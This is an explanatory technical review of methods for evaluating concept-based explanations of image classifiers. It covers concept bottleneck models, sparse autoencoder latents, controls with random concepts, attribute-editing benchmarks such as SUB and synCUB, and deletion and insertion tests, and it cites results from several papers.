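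The scores exposed one fault that concept accuracy had missed. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained two CBMs on dSprites, one of them on images whose background colour matched the class 75 per cent of the time. On clean test images, both models predicted the concepts about equally well, but the one trained with coloured backgrounds was much worse at predicting the class. Its OIS and NIS were also higher, which suggests that its concept scores carried information about the background. Another comparison included concept whitening, which uses concept labels to line up a network's internal axes with named concepts. It was at least as impure as methods that had no such labels, so training on the labels evidently doesn't guarantee pure concepts.

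Newer measures focus on information about the class. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) sorts concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the class, weakest first. It then trains one classifier on the true labels of the first few concepts and another on the model's scores for the same concepts. If the second classifier predicts the class better, the scores must contain information about the class that the labels do not.

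Skirzyński and colleagues report two related measures for their robot data. The first is the extra information that a predicted concept carries about the class, compared with the concept's true value. The second is the extra information that two predicted concepts carry about each other. A standard CBM scored 0.052 on the first and 0.012 on the second. A model called ECBM had the lowest scores, 0.002 and 0.000, but only because it predicts the class from the image and not from its concepts, so its low leakage does not count in its favour.

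### Importance, existence and location on CUB

For a classifier built on concepts, an evaluator can also check whether the concepts that matter most to a prediction are the ones people would expect. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett, 2025) proposes three measures for this and tests them on a post-hoc CBM for CUB, using concept activation vectors for 112 attributes computed from ResNet-18 embeddings.

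The global importance measure compares the final classifier's weights with the labels. For an attribute such as "black eye", it is the cosine similarity between the weights linking the attribute to each of the 200 species and the labels for those species. A value near 1 means that the attribute counts in favour of the species that have it. Aysel and colleagues found values spread widely between −1 and 1, including −0.63 for "black eye". They also made the comparison for each species, and the spotted catbird and pelagic cormorant scored close to 0. Versions that used the average concept scores, or multiplied those scores by the weights, also agreed poorly with the labels.

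These figures are less bad than they look, because very different weights can produce identical predictions. Suppose two species have an attribute and a third lacks it, so the labels are (1, 1, 0). Weights of (1, 1, −2) have a cosine of 0.58 with the labels. Adding 2 to each weight gives (3, 3, 0), with a cosine of 1, and subtracting 2 gives (−1, −1, −4), with a cosine of −0.33. All three sets of weights give the same predictions, because the shift changes every species' total by the same amount. A negative value for "black eye" therefore doesn't prove that the classifier treats black eyes as evidence against the species that have them. Subtracting the average weight and the average label before taking the cosine would remove this problem.

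The existence measure looks at single photographs. It multiplies each concept score by its weight for the predicted species, ranks the concepts by the result, and reports what share of the top l are present according to the labels:

existence = (number of the top l concepts that are present) / l

The most important concept was present in 49.3 per cent of test images, and in 55.4 per cent of those the model classified correctly. For the top five, the figures were 41.2 and 45.8 per cent. For one American redstart, the model's most important concept was "white throat", although the bird's throat was black.

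Ranking by concept score alone gave a much better result, with the top concept present in 84.3 per cent of test images. The concept scores therefore followed the labels fairly well, and the problem arose when the classifier applied its weights. Some of the apparent errors may not be mistakes. The lack of a white throat can be good evidence for a redstart, and a negative score for "white throat" multiplied by a negative weight gives a positive contribution. The existence measure counts this as a failure because the attribute is absent.

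The location measure checks where in the image a concept comes from. The last convolutional layer produces a grid of values for each of its d channels. Aysel and colleagues weight the grids by the concept vector's entries and average them to get a heatmap:

F = (1/d) Σₖ cₖEₖ

Here Eₖ is the grid for channel k, and cₖ is the matching entry of the concept vector. The test is whether the brightest part of the heatmap contains the keypoint for the right body part. Only 89 of the 112 attributes could be linked to one of 12 parts, so attributes such as overall size were left out.

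The brightest twelfth of the image for the most important concept contained the keypoint 13.3 per cent of the time. The brightest quarter contained it 33.4 per cent of the time, and the brightest half 59.0 per cent. Randomly placed regions of these sizes would contain it about 8, 25 and 50 per cent of the time, so the heatmaps did only slightly better than chance. In one photograph of a nuthatch, the heatmap for "grey leg" covered the whole bird. The concept vector may well faithfully describe something else the network represents, such as a type of bird that usually has grey legs, in which case the name is wrong.

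Aysel and colleagues describe their measures as sanity checks, not tests of whether an explanation is useful. The location measure is also crude, because a keypoint doesn't show how far a wing or belly extends. For this reason, *DisParQ* (2026), which looks for concepts that correspond to parts of objects, treats measures of overlap as undefined on CUB. Hiding a body part and checking whether the concept score changes tests more directly whether the score depends on that part. Saralajew and colleagues added such occlusion tests to their location checks.

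## Comparison with random concepts and untrained extractors

In the heatmap test on CUB, the size of a region determines how often it contains a keypoint by chance, which gives an obvious baseline for comparison. Most scores have no such obvious baseline. A matching score of 0.3 or an accuracy of 75 per cent could be impressive or worthless, and running the same test on concepts that can't mean anything shows which.

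### The two controls

The random-vector control replaces the extracted concept vectors with random directions and leaves everything else unchanged, including the embeddings. The untrained-extractor control keeps the extractor's design but skips its training, so an SAE runs with its random starting weights. Some evaluators also try random activations, which replace the concept scores with random numbers unrelated to the images.

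A reliable score should fall to its chance level when the activations are random. It should also fall clearly below the trained extractor's score when random vectors or an untrained extractor are used, but it can stay above chance. This is because some random concepts fit a label by luck and others pick up structure in the real embeddings, as with the untrained SAEs in the matching tests.

How far a score falls also depends on the metric. In the CLEVR test by Stein and colleagues, random vectors had a cosine near zero with the reference vectors, but their average precision was 0.57, far above the roughly 0.11 expected from a random ranking. In hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is almost never closely aligned with a reference vector, but an image's position along that direction still carries information that a linear model can use.

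Comparison with random concepts and untrained extractors can reveal a bad score but can't establish that a score is good. For example, a concept that follows bird species instead of wing colour would still easily score higher than random vectors.

### Metrics that barely react to training

Klotz and colleagues used these controls to test the metrics themselves. They compared trained SAEs, pooled over all their designs and dictionary sizes, with an untrained TopK SAE and with random activations. The embeddings came from CLIP, and the metrics were:

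- MATCHScore: the average F1 between each attribute and its matched latents, here without subtracting the untrained score
- TAPAScore: how reliably the matched latents switch on or off when an edited image gains or loses one attribute
- Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS): how well a trained predictor can link latents to attributes
- MonoSemanticity score (MS): how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another, with strong activations counting for more
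- CKNNA: how far images that are neighbours in the original embeddings remain neighbours in the SAE's activations

| Metric | Untrained SAE, compared with trained SAEs | Random activations, compared with trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| MATCHScore | Clearly lower | Clearly lower |
| TAPAScore | Near zero | Near zero |
| FMS | Little change on CUB, lower on COCO | Little change on CUB, lower on COCO |
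| MS | Little change | Little change |
| CKNNA | Higher | Lower |

The CKNNA result looks strange but has a plausible explanation. Random projections tend to keep nearby points close together, and an untrained encoder is a random projection followed by a step that keeps only the largest values. Training an SAE to rebuild embeddings from a few latents doesn't directly reward preserving neighbours. CKNNA may therefore correctly measure how well neighbours are preserved, but this is different from measuring interpretability.

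The small change in MS is harder to explain. A latent whose activations have nothing to do with the images should score close to the average similarity between any two images. That average is probably high in a collection made up entirely of birds, but MS also barely changed on COCO, where the scenes vary much more.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to FMS and MS. As Klotz and colleagues acknowledge, these monosemanticity scores weren't designed to rate a whole SAE, and the average they took over all latents could hide a minority of very good ones. Their control also used a single SAE design, while the trained group included JumpReLU SAEs, which have no fixed limit on active latents. F1 depends on how often a latent is active, so some of the gap in MATCHScore may come from this difference.

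The untrained control also showed that some trained SAEs had learned very little. JumpReLU SAEs with 128 or 256 latents, trained on DINOv2 embeddings of COCO, matched the labels barely better than an untrained SAE. *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (Kumar, 2026) applies the same check to measures of faithfulness. These should give a lower score to explanations built from random concepts, and the paper reports that earlier measures do not.

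### Why a classifier can work with random concepts

Schmalwasser and colleagues show that a post-hoc CBM can classify images accurately without meaningful concepts. Researchers conventionally judge CBMs by their classification accuracy, assuming that high accuracy requires such concepts.

Suppose the embeddings occupy only a flat m-dimensional slice of their d-dimensional space. Each embedding can then be written as a = Uz, where z contains m numbers and the columns of U are m perpendicular directions of length 1. Let P be a matrix whose K rows are random concept vectors. The concept scores are

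q = Pa = PUz = Mz, where M = PU

If the slice has no more dimensions than there are random vectors (K ≥ m), and the entries of P come from a normal distribution, the columns of M are linearly independent with probability 1. A matrix called the pseudoinverse, M⁺ = (MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀ, then undoes M:

M⁺q = (MᵀM)⁻¹MᵀMz = z

The original network computes its class scores as Wa. A classifier that receives only the random concept scores can compute exactly the same values:

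Wa = WUz = (WUM⁺)q

The part in brackets is a fixed matrix, so a linear classifier is enough.

The four objects provide a small example. Let z list colour (1 for red, −1 for blue) and shape (1 for sphere, −1 for cube), and suppose the random vectors happen to give

M = [1 2; 3 5], M⁻¹ = [−5 2; 3 −1]

where a semicolon separates the rows. The first concept score is then colour plus twice shape, and the second is three times colour plus five times shape.

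| Object | z | First score | Second score | −5 × first + 2 × second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red sphere | (1, 1) | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Red cube | (1, −1) | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Blue sphere | (−1, 1) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Blue cube | (−1, −1) | −3 | −8 | −1 |

Both scores are positive for spheres and negative for cubes, so neither represents colour, but the classifier still recovers colour perfectly by combining them. If someone had named the two vectors "striped" and "shiny", the classifier would appear to recognise red objects as those that are shiny and not striped, and its accuracy would not reveal the mistake.

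Recovering colour from the two random concepts depends on the exact values of their scores. If the CBM rounded each score to yes or no, both scores would indicate only shape. The two random vectors are also almost parallel within the slice, so the classifier needs large weights of opposite sign, which would amplify small errors in the scores. Extra random vectors usually make the recovery more stable.

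Real embeddings probably lie near a curved surface rather than in a flat subspace. For this case, Schmalwasser and colleagues cite a result showing that the number of random vectors needed to roughly preserve distances grows in proportion to the surface's dimension but only logarithmically with d. A classifier may then have to be nonlinear to recover the original predictions.

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, had already proved a version that doesn't require a low-dimensional slice. Take any linear function of the embedding with weights w, and approximate it as well as possible from k random concept scores. The expected squared error E(k) satisfies

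E(k) ≤ λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² for k < d, and E(k) = 0 for k ≥ d

Here λ_max is the variance of the embeddings in the direction where they vary most. With 512-dimensional embeddings, 256 random concepts halve the bound, and 512 remove the error. The bound is loose when most of the variation lies in a few directions, the case the slice argument covers.

*Concept Flow Models* (2026) proposes arranging the concepts in a tree of small decisions to make it harder for random concepts to separate the classes. A flat CBM needs on the order of d random concepts to keep the classes separable. In a tree, each decision uses only its own concepts and needs that many itself, so a tree with m decision points needs about m times as many in total.

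### Accuracy with random and meaningful concepts

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested the prediction on CUB, on Elements, and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They drew random vectors, scaled each to length 1, froze them, and trained only a linear classifier on the resulting scores. For comparison, they built post-hoc CBMs whose concepts came from Broden, a collection of images with concept labels, or from lists of words. The word lists came from the labels in CUB and Elements, a database of everyday knowledge, and the language model GPT-3.5.

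On all four datasets, accuracy rose with the number of random concepts and approached that of a classifier with no concept layer. Meaningful concepts gave only marginally higher accuracy than the same number of random ones. A separate decoder also reconstructed the original embeddings more accurately as the number of random concepts grew, which supports the explanation that the classifier simply recovers the embedding.

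Such a control can also use text instead of random vectors. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck* (Tapli, 2026) took one set of concepts from the Wikipedia page on Roman law and another from random strings. The vector a model produces for "praetor" isn't random, but it has no obvious connection with the bird photographs scored against it. This control shows whether the choice of concepts contributes anything to the accuracy.

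Srivastava and colleagues address this problem by comparing CBMs at the same number of effective concepts, meaning those the final classifier uses. With a limit of five, random concepts can no longer reproduce the whole embedding. They report that their method, VLG-CBM, beat existing ones by 4.27 to 51.09 per cent under this limit. A low limit makes accuracy more informative, but the concepts could still be wrong. VLG-CBM did badly when Schmalwasser and colleagues checked its concepts against true labels.

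### Checking the concepts directly

Schmalwasser and colleagues call a set of concept detectors faithful if it predicts the true concept labels for the task's images as well as possible. This is a form of label alignment, and a set that is faithful in this sense may include concepts the underlying network never uses.

The researchers ran the check on Elements, where each object has a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square. The network had learned to identify several objects per image, while the CBM had to classify images of a single object into 36 classes. They measured each detector's accuracy on the labels it had learned from and on the task. They also compared each detector's vector with one trained on the task's images and true labels.

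Finally, they compared two ways of getting from concepts to classes, an ordinary learned classifier and a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concepts are right. The rule can't compensate for bad concepts, so its accuracy depends on how good the concepts are.

| Source of the concept labels | Accuracy on source | Accuracy on task | Cosine | Learned classifier | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
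| Task images, true labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Very different images, such as abstract patterns | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Task images, 25% random label noise | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
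| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The learned classifier was almost perfect in every row, so its accuracy gave no information about the concepts. The fixed rule's accuracy ranged from perfect to barely above the 0.03 expected from guessing.

Concept accuracy needs its own control. If the 36 classes combine three shapes, three colours and four textures, each image has three of the ten concepts, and a detector that always outputs "no" is right 70 per cent of the time. The detectors in the second row were also 70 per cent accurate, even though the vectors were nearly perfect and the fixed rule worked. They had probably learned too high a threshold from images with several red objects, so they failed to detect a single one.

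The cosine is also a poor guide here because good detectors can have very different vectors, as with probes trained on different photographs. The detectors trained with random label noise were right 98 per cent of the time, but their cosine was 0.02. It was about the same for the three sets with labels from other models.

Leakage was a separate problem, since bad concepts don't necessarily leak more than good ones. By one measure, it was 0.56 for the detectors that made no mistakes on the task and 0.41 for those trained on the very different images. A learned classifier can exploit extra information in the scores even when the concepts are good.

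### Concepts learned from different images

Schmalwasser and colleagues trace the bad concepts to two causes. One is a shift between the images that supply the concept and the images in the task. Ramaswamy and colleagues had shown that the choice of labelled images can change an explanation completely. Schmalwasser and colleagues add a bound from domain adaptation theory. A detector's error on the task images is at most its error on the concept images, plus a measure of how much the network's representations of the two sets differ, plus the smallest combined error any single detector could achieve on both sets.

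To estimate the difference, they train a second classifier to tell from the embeddings which set an image came from. If it is wrong on a share ε of the images, the estimated difference is

d̂ = 2(1 − 2ε)

An ε of 0.5 means the classifier can only guess, which gives a difference of 0. With an ε of 0.05, the difference is 1.8. The estimate doesn't require concept labels for the task's images, so it can also be used on ordinary datasets.

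On Elements, the estimate correlated at more than 0.9 with the actual loss of accuracy when detectors moved between sets. For CUB and Broden, the correlation was above 0.85, but two collections give only four pairings of source and target, and two of those pair a collection with itself.

The bound is useful only if the concept means the same thing in both sets, so that one detector could work well on both. "Red" meets this condition in Elements by construction. To compare CUB with Broden, the researchers had to match CUB's "upperparts" with Broden's "body", which isn't quite the same. The estimate can also give false alarms, since a difference in backgrounds would make two sets easy to tell apart even if the detector ignores backgrounds.

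### Systematic mistakes in labels from other models

The other source is mistakes in the labels. Many post-hoc CBMs get their concept labels from a vision-language model, which can judge whether an image fits a phrase such as "striped wing". Let δ(x) be the supplied label for image x minus the true one, and let f(x) be the embedding. At the point where training on the supplied labels stops, the slope of the error on the true labels is proportional to the average of

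δ(x) f(x)ᵀ

If this average is zero, training on the true labels would have given the same detector. The average is zero when the labels contain no mistakes or when the mistakes are uncorrelated with every coordinate of the embedding.

Suppose the labelling model mislabels blue spheres as red but labels the other three objects correctly. Let colour and shape be the two coordinates, with red and sphere as +1. Averaging the coordinates over all four objects, with the correctly labelled ones counted as zero, gives ¼ × (−1, 1), so the mistakes depend on both colour and shape. A probe trained on these labels learns a direction halfway between the red and sphere directions.

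Schmalwasser and colleagues argue that random mistakes cancel out. This is right in practice, but random flips don't quite meet their condition, because a flip can only turn a "yes" into a "no" for a red object and a "no" into a "yes" for a blue one. If a quarter of the labels flip at random, the average in the example is (−0.25, 0). The probe still points exactly towards red and classifies every object correctly, but it gives red objects a probability of 0.75 instead of nearly 1. The condition is therefore stricter than necessary for correct yes-or-no answers, which fits the 98 per cent accuracy of the detectors trained with random label noise.

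The researchers propose measuring the average size of the label mistakes and the absolute Pearson correlation between the mistakes for each concept and each coordinate of the embedding. They expect problems only when both are large. On Elements, the mistakes of all three labelling models correlated with the embeddings. Grounding DINO, which finds objects that match a written description, labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly but labelled many other concepts poorly. It was trained on natural photographs, whereas Elements shows geometric shapes on a white background.

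The correlation is less convincing as a way of choosing between labelling models. Schmalwasser and colleagues prefer Grounding DINO because its average correlation was the lowest, at 0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. The fixed rule gives the opposite order, with accuracies of 0.04, 0.54 and 0.78. This reversal gives no reason to trust the correlation's ranking, though it may not mean much, because the three correlations are very close together and Grounding DINO's labels went through a different training method.

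On CUB, the researchers used the human annotations of the first 50 attributes as the truth. The mistakes of all three models again correlated significantly with the embeddings, while flipping 40 per cent of the labels at random produced no such correlation. This shows that the mistakes on CUB are systematic, but not how much they damage the concepts, because the researchers didn't test a fixed rule from attributes to species.

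## Tests that change an attribute or remove a concept

A concept can match its label and score far above every random control, yet still track something that is only correlated with the attribute. If most red-breasted birds in a collection are cardinals, a latent that responds to cardinals will match "red breast" well, and scoring the same photographs again won't show which of the two it responds to. Evaluators therefore repaint the breast and check whether the latent responds, or remove the concept from the embedding and check whether the prediction changes.

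### Swapping one attribute of a bird

*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tested concept bottleneck models (CBMs) on birds that don't exist, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. A CBM trained on CUB predicted exactly the same concepts for this bird as for an ordinary blue jay, including a blue crown. Tests on CUB can't expose this fault, because they use the same 200 species as the training set.

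SUB contains 38,400 generated images, 50 for each of 768 combinations of a CUB species and an attribute it normally lacks. Bader and colleagues used the image generator FLUX.1-dev, which often ignores an unusual request and draws an ordinary blue jay. Generators of this type start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step, so the researchers steered the process with a second image:

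1. Start two images from the same noise. One prompt asks for a blue jay with a yellow crown, the other for any bird with a yellow crown, which the generator can draw easily.
2. At each step, compare the noise that the generator would remove from each image. Where the two predictions are close, use their average for both images. Elsewhere, keep them separate.
3. Start by averaging everywhere, then reduce the averaged share to zero, so that the two images can end up as different birds.
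4. Throw away the second image.

Bader and colleagues kept the 33 species that a separate bird classifier recognised in every one of 20 generated images. They also kept 45 attributes that InternVL, a model that answers questions about images, could identify in CUB photographs at least 90 per cent of the time. For each of the 1,485 combinations of species and attribute, the researchers generated 500 images, asked InternVL which attribute the bird had, and kept the 50 images for which it gave the correct answer with the most confidence. Volunteers then checked 40 images per attribute, and the researchers dropped the attributes and combinations that did badly, which left 32 attributes.

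In a separate check, volunteers chose the attribute from all the options for that body part and picked the intended one 94.0 per cent of the time. They recognised the species less reliably, identifying the intended one in more than half of the images for 27 of the 33 species and in more than 90 per cent for only 10. Bader and colleagues accept this because they mainly want each attribute to appear in unfamiliar combinations. But when an image no longer clearly shows the intended species, a wrong answer is weaker evidence that the model memorised that species' attributes.

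The next table covers the 17 attributes that SUB shares with the usual list of 112 CUB attributes. An independent CBM learns concepts and species separately, unlike a joint one. Soft labels record the annotators' certainty instead of a yes or no. A concept embedding model (CEM) is a CBM with a vector for each concept.

| Model | Training labels | Added attribute detected (%) | Removed attribute still predicted (%) | Accuracy on CUB (%) |
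|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, independent | Class-level | 40.8 | 48.4 | 95.9 |
| CBM, joint | Class-level | 34.3 | 46.0 | 96.1 |
| CBM, independent | Image-level | 32.8 | 26.4 | 81.6 |
| CBM, joint | Image-level | 27.1 | 32.9 | 83.4 |
| CBM, independent | Class-level, soft | 12.9 | 6.0 | 84.8 |
| CBM, one network per concept | Class-level | 0.4 | 0.0 | 78.3 |
| CEM | Class-level | 45.7 | 12.8 | 77.9 |
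| Volunteers | None | 94.0 | 3.2 | 79.4 |

Bader and colleagues stress that every model detected the added attribute less often than a coin toss would. A coin toss is an odd baseline, though, because most attributes are absent from most birds, so a reasonable detector predicts "absent" more often than "present". The CBM with one network per concept almost never predicts "present", yet its accuracy on CUB is 78 per cent.

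Comparing the two middle columns is more informative. The CBMs trained on ordinary class-level labels predicted the removed attribute more often than its replacement, as they would if they were inferring attributes from the species. Image-level labels helped only a little. The CEM detected the replacement in 46 per cent of images and the removed attribute in 13 per cent, so it seems to respond at least partly to what the image shows. This is better than one would expect from the paper's general conclusion that the predictions of all the tested CBMs lack grounding in the target concepts.

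Some of the drop from CUB to SUB may come from the change from photographs to generated images rather than from the new combinations. Running the same CBMs on generated birds with their normal attributes would separate the two effects.

CLIP and similar models did somewhat better. They chose one attribute from a group by comparing the image's embedding with the embedding of each phrase. The best of the six chose the added attribute 46.8 per cent of the time, against 9.3 per cent for guessing. All six chose the removed attribute in 18 to 27 per cent of cases, two to three times as often as guessing. These results matter for extractors that work on CLIP embeddings, but a wrong choice doesn't prove that the image embedding lacks the attribute, because the phrase's embedding may point in a direction that represents the attribute poorly.

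### Pairs that differ in one attribute

SUB does not include an unedited image to compare with each edited bird. An evaluator can see that a latent is active for a blue jay with a yellow crown, but not whether the crown activated it. Klotz and colleagues therefore made two sets of paired images, synCUB and synCOCO. Blurring the crown would also produce a pair, but it would hide the crown's shape and pattern as well as its colour.

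synCUB starts from SUB's 33 species and 45 attributes. The image editor Flux2 was given a photograph of a bird and a reference photograph of another bird with the desired attribute. It was prompted to change only that attribute and preserve the bird's identity, its pose and the background. Each edit removes one attribute and adds another, for example by replacing a plain breast with a spotted one.

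COCO scenes are harder to edit because an added object often looks out of place, so Klotz and colleagues only removed objects. Removing several at once had proved unstable, so they chose the object type with the fewest examples in the scene, picking the largest if there was a tie, and asked Flux2 to erase it.

To check the edits, the researchers trained a classifier on the original images of each collection and flagged every pair in which it got the edited attribute wrong, before or after the edit. This flagged 54 per cent of the synCUB pairs and 72 per cent of the synCOCO pairs. Because the classifier may itself predict attributes from the species and so flag a good edit, four of the researchers reviewed flagged pairs by eye.

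| | synCUB | synCOCO |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs generated | 3,063 | 9,000 |
| Pairs kept | 2,933 | 2,534 |
| Attributes or object types changed | 43 | 79 |
| Checked by eye | Flagged pairs only | Every pair kept |

Reviewers manually checked the 2,504 synCOCO pairs that the classifier had passed and rejected 36 per cent of them, mostly because part of the object remained. For synCUB, nobody reviewed all the unflagged pairs. Klotz and colleagues mixed 150 flagged and 150 unflagged pairs and judged them again without knowing which had been flagged. They rejected 10.7 per cent of the unflagged pairs, so they estimated the remaining error rate at roughly 10 per cent.

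That estimate may be optimistic. The blind review also rejected 20.7 per cent of the flagged pairs, whereas the original review had removed only 130, or about 8 per cent. The reviewers were apparently stricter the second time, and on another look they might reject some of the flagged pairs they had originally kept.

### Scoring the response to an edit

Klotz and colleagues use the original photographs to match attributes to the groups of up to three latents described earlier, then test those groups on the edited pairs. A match that arose by chance on the photographs is unlikely to pass the second test.

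Let z be the list of latents for the original image and ẑ the list for the edited one, with 1 for on and 0 for off. A group counts as on if any of its latents is on. For the attribute that the edit adds, the response is

δ_add = max ẑᵢ − max zᵢ, over the latents i matched to that attribute

This is 1 if the group switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if nothing changes. The response δ_rem has the same formula but uses the latents matched to the attribute that the edit removes. Averaging over all the pairs gives Δ_add and Δ_rem, and the Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score is

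TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

Suppose there are ten pairs. The added attribute's latents switch on in seven and off in one, so Δ_add is (7 − 1)/10 = 0.6. The removed attribute's latents switch off in five and never switch on, so Δ_rem is −0.5. The TAPAScore is 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1, out of a possible 2. On synCOCO, where edits only remove objects, Δ_add is 0 by definition, so the highest possible score is 1.

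The latent that follows cardinals would score close to zero, because repainting a bird's breast doesn't turn it into a cardinal. A latent that is always on would also score zero, and so would one that switches at random, because its correct and incorrect changes cancel out. But a score of 1 could mean that a group responds to every addition and no removal, so Δ_add and Δ_rem are worth reading separately.

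Latents that react to any edit could also get a high score, so Klotz and colleagues checked how often the groups matched to untouched attributes changed state. The average was 0.12 on synCOCO and 0.21 on synCUB, which they describe as low. On synCUB, though, an edit still switched about one in five of these groups on average. Some of these changes may come from latents that several attributes share, and others from the editor.

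### When matching and editing disagree

If label alignment were a good guide to encoding, the SAEs with the best matching scores would also respond best to edits. Among SAEs trained on CLIP embeddings of CUB, this holds for two of the four designs, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, whose scores on both measures rise and fall together as the dictionary grows.

In TopK SAEs, the TAPAScore peaks early and then falls sharply while the matching score climbs. An evaluator who chose a TopK SAE by its agreement with the labels would therefore pick one that responds relatively poorly to the attributes. In JumpReLU SAEs, by contrast, the groups' responses to edits stay fairly steady at all sizes.

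Finer splitting could produce this pattern. A large dictionary can have one latent that activates on red-breasted finches and another that activates on cardinals. Together they match "red breast" closely in the photographs, but neither activates on a jay whose breast has been repainted red, because it is not a finch or a cardinal. Klotz and colleagues show the decline but do not test this explanation.

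The two scores diverge more on COCO. Both rise until the dictionary has about 512 to 1,024 latents. Beyond that, the matching score levels off, while the TAPAScore falls for BatchTopK and TopK, and for JumpReLU only at the largest size. Matryoshka improves up to 2,048 latents but scores lower overall. Across all designs and sizes, the correlation between the matching score and the TAPAScore is positive on synCUB, but on synCOCO it is close to zero for groups of latents and negative for single latents. In scenes, a latent can match an object's label by responding to things that often appear with the object. For example, the tennis latent that matched "sports ball" would probably stay active after the editor had erased the ball.

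Klotz and colleagues recommend medium-sized dictionaries, but the advice depends on the model. With embeddings from DINOv2, the decline at large sizes was milder on both sets, and Matryoshka SAEs on synCUB responded best at the largest sizes. In TopK SAEs with 1,024 latents, allowing at most 16 or 32 to be active at once gave the best balance between the two scores.

A latent that responds well to an edit may be reacting to something else that the editor changed. If Flux2 makes the light a little warmer whenever it paints a breast red, a latent for warm light will look like a latent for "red breast", and a reviewer might not notice the difference. Editing the same birds in other ways that use red, or passing them through the editor without asking for a change, would help to rule this out. A poor response is just as ambiguous, since the problem may be in the SAE, the model or the edit. These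 tests also examine only the embedding, so a latent can respond perfectly to breast colour even when the model's predictions don't depend on it.

### Deleting and inserting concepts

An evaluator can test whether a prediction depends on a concept by removing the concept. *FACE* describes two versions of this test for concepts found by matrix factorisation, which approximates an embedding as a sum of concept vectors, each multiplied by its score. Concept deletion sets the scores to zero one at a time, starting with the concept that the explanation ranks as most important, and records the model's accuracy after each step. Concept insertion begins with an empty embedding and restores the concepts in the same order.

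Suppose an explanation has three concepts, and removing them one by one lowers accuracy from 1.0 to 0.4, 0.2 and then 0. The deletion score is the area above this curve, which is 0.63 if straight lines join the points. If the explanation had ranked the concepts badly, accuracy might have stayed at 1.0 after the first removal, then fallen to 0.8 and 0, for a score of only 0.23. In the insertion test, a good ranking makes accuracy rise early, so the area below the curve should be large.

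Both tests assume that the sum of concepts can replace the embedding, and this can fail before any concept is removed. *FACE* took images that a network classified perfectly and replaced their embeddings with the sums found by CRAFT. Accuracy on images of trains fell to 40 per cent. A small error in the embedding can greatly change the prediction if it lies in a direction the classifier is sensitive to.

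The method proposed in *FACE* therefore adds a penalty to the factorisation:

minimise ½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ · KL(h(A) ‖ h(UWᵀ))

A contains the embeddings, UWᵀ contains the sums of concepts, and h turns either into class probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities from UWᵀ are from those from A. By a known inequality, the absolute differences in probability add up to at most √(2 KL), so if the divergence for an image is 0.02, they total no more than 0.2. With this penalty, accuracy stayed at 100 per cent for every class in the same check. But the penalty directly trains the method to get the last point of the insertion curve right, where all concepts are restored, and accuracy at that point doesn't show that any single concept is correct.

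Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, list six earlier deletion tests, which nobody had compared with one another. The tests remove concepts in five ways: ACE paints the relevant pixels grey, and other methods fill them in with plausible background, mask them, set concept scores to zero, or set some of the network's weights to zero.

They also argue that deletion can't measure faithfulness reliably, partly because a score of zero may not mean that the concept is absent. Suppose a model's colour score is 3 for red objects and 1 for blue ones. Setting the score to 0 would represent an object bluer than any in the data, rather than one of unknown colour. Replacing the score with those of many other images and averaging the results would come closer to removing the information, but it takes a lot of computation.

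The other reason is that deletion can create embeddings that no real image would produce. A network's behaviour on such embeddings is unpredictable, and someone can even make it misleading on purpose. Kumar and Ahuja cite work in which researchers altered a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs so that explanations based on those inputs hid the model's use of a forbidden feature.

This objection is weaker for deletions just before the last layer, where most concept extraction takes place. The last layer is usually linear, so removing a concept changes each class score by exactly the amount the concept had contributed, even if the resulting embedding is unrealistic. This is not guaranteed for deletions in the pixels or in an earlier layer. In every layer, redundancy can still hide a concept's role, as in the earlier example of the red cubes.

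### Rebuilding a classifier from labelled concepts

An evaluator can also try to reproduce the model's predictions from the concepts alone. Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues did this with labelled attributes in *Now You See Me (CME)* (2020). They trained a classifier to predict each attribute from each layer of a network and kept the layer that gave the fewest errors. They then trained a simple model, such as a decision tree, to predict the network's outputs from the predicted attributes. Fidelity is the share of unseen images on which the simple model and the network agree.

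On dSprites, one network classified images by shape and another by shape and size together. With attribute labels for only 100 images, the simple models agreed with the first network on 100.0 per cent of images and with the second on 99.3 per cent. The classifiers were accurate for the attributes that each task required and poor for the irrelevant ones.

On CUB, the original network identified 82.7 per cent of birds correctly. The simple model, working from 112 attributes with class-level labels, agreed with it on only 74.4 per cent of images and was correct on 70.8 per cent. A CBM trained on the same attributes reached 75.7 per cent accuracy. Kazhdan and colleagues inferred that the network must rely on other information, because the attributes a model can learn from the photographs aren't enough to explain its accuracy.

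The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Net2Vec, an older method, reached only 24.5 and 38.3 per cent fidelity on the two dSprites networks. Those networks clearly used shape and size, so the low figures are due to a poor method of reading the attributes. The same could be true on CUB, where the classifiers got at least four attributes wrong in a quarter of the test images.

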